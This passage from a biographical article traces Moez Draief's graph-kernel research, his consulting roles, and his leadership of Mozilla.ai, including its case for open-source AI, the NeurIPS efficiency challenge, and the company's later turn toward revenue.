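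Draief and colleagues first tested KONG without ordering, on nine standard collections of graphs, most of them molecules. It was more accurate than three older kernels on five collections and came second on the other four. On MUTAG, a collection of molecules that may cause mutations, its accuracy was 87.8%, against 84.9% for the next best kernel. On NCI1, another set of molecules, it scored 76.4%, below the 81.4% of the widely used Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel.

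They then tried three collections with ordered neighbours. The tasks were to sort web-browsing records into six types, guess the gender of film reviewers from ratings, and pick out shoppers at a particular stage of life from their purchases. To isolate the effect of order, they also ran the method with the neighbours shuffled. With 80% of the graphs used for training, the accuracies were:

| Task | Pairs in true order | Pairs in shuffled order | Single labels |
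|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 99.95% | 99.81% | 99.88% |
| Film ratings | 67.68% | 67.01% | 65.83% |
| Shopping | 90.56% | 90.57% | 90.53% |

Draief and colleagues conclude that the order of neighbours can improve accuracy significantly, but the gains are small. The shopping scores are almost uninformative, because only about 9% of shoppers were in the target group and a program that always answered "no" would be right about 91% of the time. (The paper gives the group's share as 0.0945%, evidently a slip for 9.45%, since 0.0945% of the 1,565 shoppers would be only one or two people.) A fairer measure is how often the program ranks a shopper from the group above one from outside it. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, while the program scored 61.9% with neighbours in their true order and 61.1% with the order shuffled.

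The savings in size are more impressive. For the web-browsing graphs, KONG matched the accuracy of the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel with vectors of 203 entries instead of 20,359. For the film ratings, KONG's vectors had 326 entries, while the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel's had more than two million. However, a simpler kernel that counts short walks through the graph needed only 136 entries for the film ratings, and was less accurate by under one percentage point.

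Graph learning has since shifted from kernels, whose designers decide in advance what to count, towards neural networks, which learn from examples which features of a graph matter. Until recently, researchers had to train a separate network for each kind of data and task. In *Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph*, Sato (2026) trained a single model, Acacia, on links between web pages and applied it to other graphs without further training. Given one or two examples from each of seven categories in Cora, a standard network of research papers, Acacia put 54% of new papers in the right category, compared with 14% for guessing.

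### Capgemini and the DataIQ interview

Draief moved from Huawei to the consultancy Capgemini, but sources conflict on when. The Org lists him at Huawei from 2015 to 2019 and at Capgemini from 2018 to 2022, so each job overlaps with the one before. LSE says he entered industry in 2016. In the undated DataIQ interview, he says he joined Capgemini two years earlier. The interviewer asks about his priorities for 2022, which suggests that the interview took place in late 2021 or early 2022 and that he joined in 2019 or early 2020.

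He most likely joined Huawei around 2016 and Capgemini in 2019. He was still publishing from Huawei in May 2018, the date on the KONG paper. The overlaps in The Org's dates could be mistakes, or he could have held two posts at once.

LSE gives Draief's title at Capgemini as Global Chief Scientist and Vice President of Data Science and Engineering. DataIQ calls him Vice President Analytics at Capgemini Invent, the group's consulting arm. Bain says he was a partner at "a leading global consultancy", where he ran the data science and engineering practice for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It doesn't name the firm, but the description fits Capgemini.

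His clients were in the public sector, financial services, life sciences and telecommunications. He told DataIQ that his teams helped them decide on an AI strategy, put AI systems into use and train their employees to manage the changes. The pandemic had pushed many clients to move their data to the cloud, which raised questions about cost and which country to keep the data in. His goal for 2022 was to make projects begun during the pandemic part of clients' everyday business, with benefits their boards could measure.

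Draief also expected more breakthroughs in advanced analytics over the next decade, and thought they would bring "many risks to our privacy, jobs and society". He wanted to help academics, governments, regulators, international organisations and companies anticipate these risks while encouraging innovation. He didn't propose specific rules or explain how the harms might come about. The interview, which DataIQ published as part of its lists of influential people in the field, is mainly a professional profile and deals with the risks of AI in only a few sentences.

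## Leading Mozilla.ai and the case for open-source AI

On 22 March 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox web browser, announced the launch of Mozilla.ai, with Draief as managing director. The Mozilla Foundation, its parent organisation, put in $30 million. The new company's purpose was to reduce some of the risks Draief had described to DataIQ about a year earlier.

### The launch

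The Foundation owned all of Mozilla.ai, but the company was not a non-profit, according to TechCrunch's *Mozilla launches a new startup focused on ‘trustworthy’ AI*. Although it had to follow the Mozilla Manifesto, the group's statement of principles, it could sell products and turn successful projects into separate businesses. Draief saw this as an advantage because it gave the company flexibility that non-profits lack.

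Mozilla.ai planned to hire about 25 engineers, scientists and product managers. Some of the early work would be on large language models, for example tools that let people check the sources behind a chatbot's answer. The rest would be on recommendation systems, the programs that choose what people see on YouTube or TikTok. Mozilla.ai wanted users and communities to be able to adjust these systems to their own values. The board consisted of Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, Karim Lakhani of Harvard and Navrina Singh, chief executive of Credo AI. Draief promised to release code that year but expected changing the industry to take several years.

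Bain says that Draief "founded and led" Mozilla.ai, but Surman told TechCrunch that Mozilla decided in mid-2022 to build trustworthy AI itself, and then looked for someone with both academic and industry experience to lead the work. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* also credits Surman with leading the company's creation. Draief was therefore its first leader but not the person who thought of it, though he may still have shaped its plans a good deal. According to a garbled translation of a later interview on TRPlane, Mozilla hurried out the launch as public interest in AI grew, and Draief then took the company out of public view to work out what to do next.

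Some press coverage credits Draief with Surman's words. Know Your Mobile quotes Draief as saying that two decades of social media and smartphones have made people cautious. The sentence is reworded from Mozilla's launch post, which lists the board as Lakhani, Singh and "myself" and so must be by Surman. Silicon Republic's *Mozilla launches $30m start-up to build trustworthy AI* correctly attributes other sentences from the post to Surman. Draief gave his own views in an article he wrote with Surman and in short comments to journalists.

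### The argument for an open-source toolkit

Surman and Draief (2023), in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, made the case for the company in Fortune on the day it launched. They write that the big technology companies supplied the computing power and much of the money behind most of the new AI models, and are now rolling out the cloud services that startups will need to use those models. If these companies lock up this market, Surman and Draief argue, it will be nearly impossible to change course, and the harms of the last era of technology, such as monopolies, misinformation and economic imbalances between regions, will get worse.

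They propose an open-source toolkit that would let anyone add AI that is "trustworthy by default" to an app. Startups would contribute recommendation engines that give users control instead of just maximising the time they spend. Researchers would contribute ways to detect fabricated or deceptive model output, and Mozilla had already begun working with one team on this. Western governments would pay for research clouds so that academics, startups and non-profits could attempt projects as large as the big companies'. Mozilla.ai would start by building a "trust layer", a set of tools that sit on top of large language models.

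They also imagine a successful outcome in which everyone has an AI assistant to deal with shops, social networks and the government on their behalf. The user would own the assistant and a trusted third party would run it, so that it didn't work for any of the organisations it negotiated with. A network of small companies, or a cooperative of developers, might own the cloud computing it ran on.

The link between monopoly and misinformation is the weakest part of the argument. Surman and Draief don't explain why concentrated ownership of computing would produce more falsehoods. They seem to rely on the example of social media, where a few large companies built feeds to hold people's attention.

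Draief told TechCrunch that small, trustworthy AI startups would struggle to stay independent while Amazon, Google and Microsoft rushed to consolidate the field. He told Verdict that in his experience people almost always discussed risk and responsibility at the start of a project, but that speed of deployment and technical performance then "pushed these good intentions to the sidelines". He also noted that technology companies were laying off their responsible-AI teams just as they put more generative AI into their products.

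The comment to Verdict supports building ready-made tools, because a team in a hurry is more likely to add a safeguard that takes an hour than one that takes a month. But it also suggests that quicker safeguards solve only part of the problem if companies drop them because they care more about speed. TechCrunch was similarly sceptical because voluntary frameworks and one-off tools have rarely changed much.

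The harms Draief discussed were already familiar from social media and the technology industry. Neither the Fortune article nor these comments mention human extinction or loss of control over AI, and he seems to have made no public statement on either subject.

### One model, one GPU, one day

The best-documented project of Draief's time at Mozilla.ai is a competition in November 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. PyTorch and Microsoft Research led it, and Mozilla.ai was a co-sponsor and evaluator. Mozilla.ai describes the work in *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*.

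Entrants had 24 hours and a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, to fine-tune a language model. To fine-tune a model is to take one already trained on general text and train it a little further on chosen data. One track used the Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the other used the A100, a more expensive chip with more memory. Entrants had to start from an approved open model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they could use only open data not generated by a language model.

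Many of them made the task small enough with methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, arranged in large tables. LoRA leaves these tables unchanged and learns a correction to add to each one. It builds each correction by multiplying a tall, thin table by a short, wide one, so it has fewer numbers to learn. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full correction has about 16.8 million numbers. If the tall table has eight columns and the wide one has eight rows, LoRA learns only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

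The organisers first tested entries on part of HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, and then on tasks that the entrants had not seen. An entry's win rate on a task was the share of rivals it beat, and its final score was the geometric mean of its win rates, which favours all-rounders. An entry that beats 90% of its rivals on one task and 10% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, while an entry that beats half of them on both scores 0.5.

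Mozilla.ai checked whether entries followed the rules, repeated the fine-tuning for some of them and published the resulting models. Many entrants had started from Meta's Llama 2 or from a model by the French company Mistral. A few chose Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and it performed very well. Carefully selecting training data by hand proved extremely important.

Reproducing other people's results was difficult. Each entry came in a package with the software it needed, which should have made it easy to run again, but every package had its own complications. One took up 100 gigabytes because it contained several versions of the training data. One evaluation stopped halfway because HELM tried to download data from a server that was down. These are ordinary engineering problems, but they matter to the case for openness because outsiders can't easily check a published model without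 repeating the steps that produced it.

### From lm-buddy to Lumigator

The company turned its early experiments into lm-buddy, a framework for fine-tuning and evaluating language models. According to *Open Source in the Age of LLMs*, a company post from spring 2024, it then began work on a product early that year, a platform where organisations could develop, run and evaluate their own models with open-source tools. Its engineers also improved other people's software, for example by changing a widely used testing program so that it could evaluate a model on the user's own server through an interface like OpenAI's.

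The product was probably Lumigator, or grew into it. Boykis (2025), in *Everything I did in 2024*, says she spent that year designing, building, naming and open-sourcing Lumigator, an application for evaluating language models. It runs several models on a user's data and recommends one for the job. Work on it therefore began while Draief was in charge, although there is little record of which technical decisions he made himself. The recommendation systems that Mozilla promised at the launch don't appear in these accounts of the company's work.

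### Tools and dependence on closed models

Most of the remedy in the Fortune article doesn't address the problem that a few companies own the computing power, because free software doesn't give anyone else more of it. A trust layer could even help those companies, since Surman and Draief suggest adding one to products like ChatGPT, which would then be safer to use but just as closed. Mozilla.ai itself rented its GPUs from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and its fellow sponsors of the efficiency challenge included Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

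Mozilla, rather than Draief himself, argues that tools make it easier to leave closed models. The company's *The cost of cutting-edge* notes that a single advanced GPU can cost $30,000 and warns that such costs may leave a few large companies in control of powerful models. It proposes tools to help organisations find a suitable open model, fine-tune it on their own data and test it. A small specialised model could then replace a large closed one for a particular job.

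The efficiency challenge supports part of this, since it showed that people can fine-tune a useful model on one GPU in a day. But every entrant had to start from a model that someone else had paid to train. Such tools mostly shift dependence from companies that sell access to companies that give models away. Users still benefit, because they can keep running a downloaded model even if its developer raises prices or closes down.

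Convenience is another reason to think tools matter. Jane Silber, Mozilla.ai's interim chief executive after Draief, writes in *Empowering developers with open AI tools for a trustworthy future* that many developers choose ChatGPT by default because they know it and can connect to it easily. She adds that open models are better in most cases, but gives no evidence. Boykis found that new tools, to succeed, had to work with the interfaces of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. OpenAI's early lead thus affects how people write even open-source tools. But if an open model copies OpenAI's interface, a developer can switch to it without rewriting the rest of the program.

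Switching also requires open models that are good enough, and by 2026 there were plenty. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of the price, and open models overall were about four months behind. However, "open" usually means only that people can download the weights. None of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report*, Hogg (2026) interprets the July edition to mean that the main competition is now over the "harness", the software around a model that connects it to tools and data. If so, Draief and Surman were right to think that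 the layer above the model would matter, although the developers of closed models can build harnesses too.

Public research computing is the only part of their plan that deals directly with who owns the computers. Mozilla's report gives an example from Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Surman has since given governments a more prominent place in his case for open AI. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) looks to "middle powers" such as Canada and the European Union for an alternative to a handful of laboratories.

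### The misuse of open models

A trust layer does little against people who want to do harm, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the layer. In *With AIs Wide Open*, an October 2023 Mozilla podcast episode, David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, said that an intelligence agency could use Llama 2 in a large disinformation campaign. The Fortune article asks whether people will use AI's convincing lies as a weapon, but doesn't consider whether open models would make this easier. Draief doesn't appear in the episode and seems not to have answered the objection elsewhere.

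Other guests did answer it. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who advises Mozilla, argued that outsiders need access to training data to find the abusive and biased material in it. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said openness comes in degrees and developers should choose the right degree for each model. Andriy Mulyar, whose company Nomic makes the open chatbot GPT4All, said the technology isn't going away and he worried more about one or two companies controlling the flow of AI-generated information.

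Birhane's point is a good argument for opening datasets, but it concerns bias more than misuse, and she accepted that bad actors could download fully open models. Luccioni's approach would let developers hold back the riskiest models, but it leaves open who should decide which those are. Mulyar's reply is closest to Surman and Draief's argument, because he weighed the danger of misuse against that of concentrated power. But he didn't show that misuse is the smaller danger, and he pointed out that someone could cheaply build chatbots to persuade 10,000 voters one by one. Mozilla has not settled the question either. Surman wrote in its *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, from August 2026, that where the guardrails should sit was still up for discussion.

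### Departure and the turn to revenue

Draief led Mozilla.ai for at least fourteen months. The dates of its leaders are as follows:

| Leader | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Moez Draief | managing director | March 2023 to at least about May 2024 |
| Jane Silber | interim chief executive | in post by about February 2025 |
| John Dickerson | chief executive | mid-March 2025 to at least June 2026 |

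Draief last appears in the job in a Mozilla Foundation post from about May 2024, which lists him among the group's senior leaders. Mozilla does not seem to have announced his departure, and his reasons are not public. A Mozilla leadership update in early 2025 did not mention him. It named Silber as the head of Mozilla.ai and said that Mozilla hoped to appoint a permanent chief executive by the end of the year. It also said that Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, was leaving its boards. Baker's farewell post that February, *building a better world through technology* (Baker, 2025), evidently refers to the update as recent, so Draief must have left in the nine months or so before that post.

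Dickerson, a computer scientist, had co-founded the AI monitoring company Arthur. He said in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025) that Mozilla.ai had begun as "more of a pure R&D lab" and that his job was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside investors. By that August its main tools were Lumigator, a collection of templates called Blueprints, and two programs that let developers switch between language models or between systems for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using other software.

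Dickerson also planned a commercial product for office workers who didn't write software but wanted to automate repetitive tasks. It would use the company's open-source components but would not be open source. This is awkward for a company that Mozilla created to build an open alternative, but it doesn't contradict the launch plan. Surman had said from the start that there was a commercial market for trustworthy AI, and Draief had defended the company's freedom to make money.

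The product was very probably Octonous, which *Join Mozilla.ai* calls the company's "flagship SaaS product" (online software sold by subscription). A user describes a task, chooses an AI model and approves each action before Octonous carries it out in the user's other apps. In late 2026 the home page, *We’re building a future where AI works for you*, also listed Otari, an open-source program that helps engineering teams control costs and security when they use several language models. The page no longer listed Lumigator among the open tools.

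According to AI Engineer, Mozilla.ai was still looking for a product that enough customers wanted, and it restructured in 2026. Mozilla still listed Dickerson as chief executive in June, but not in late November. In early December it listed only a chief of staff and a vice president of engineering as the company's leadership. Surman was the only original board member left, serving alongside Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer.

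### Bain & Company

The date Draief joined Bain is not public. He belongs to the firm's Digital practice, though an older version of his Bain profile placed him in a practice called Vector. He advises senior executives in Britain, Europe, the Middle East and Africa on AI strategy, reorganising research and development, and new digital businesses. He has clients in telecommunications and life sciences, industries he also served at Capgemini.

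Bain says Draief also advised Mozilla Ventures, the group's investment fund. Bain describes Mozilla.ai as a platform for developing, coordinating and evaluating AI agents. That description fits the company's products under Dickerson better than its work under Draief, which was mainly on fine-tuning and evaluating language models.
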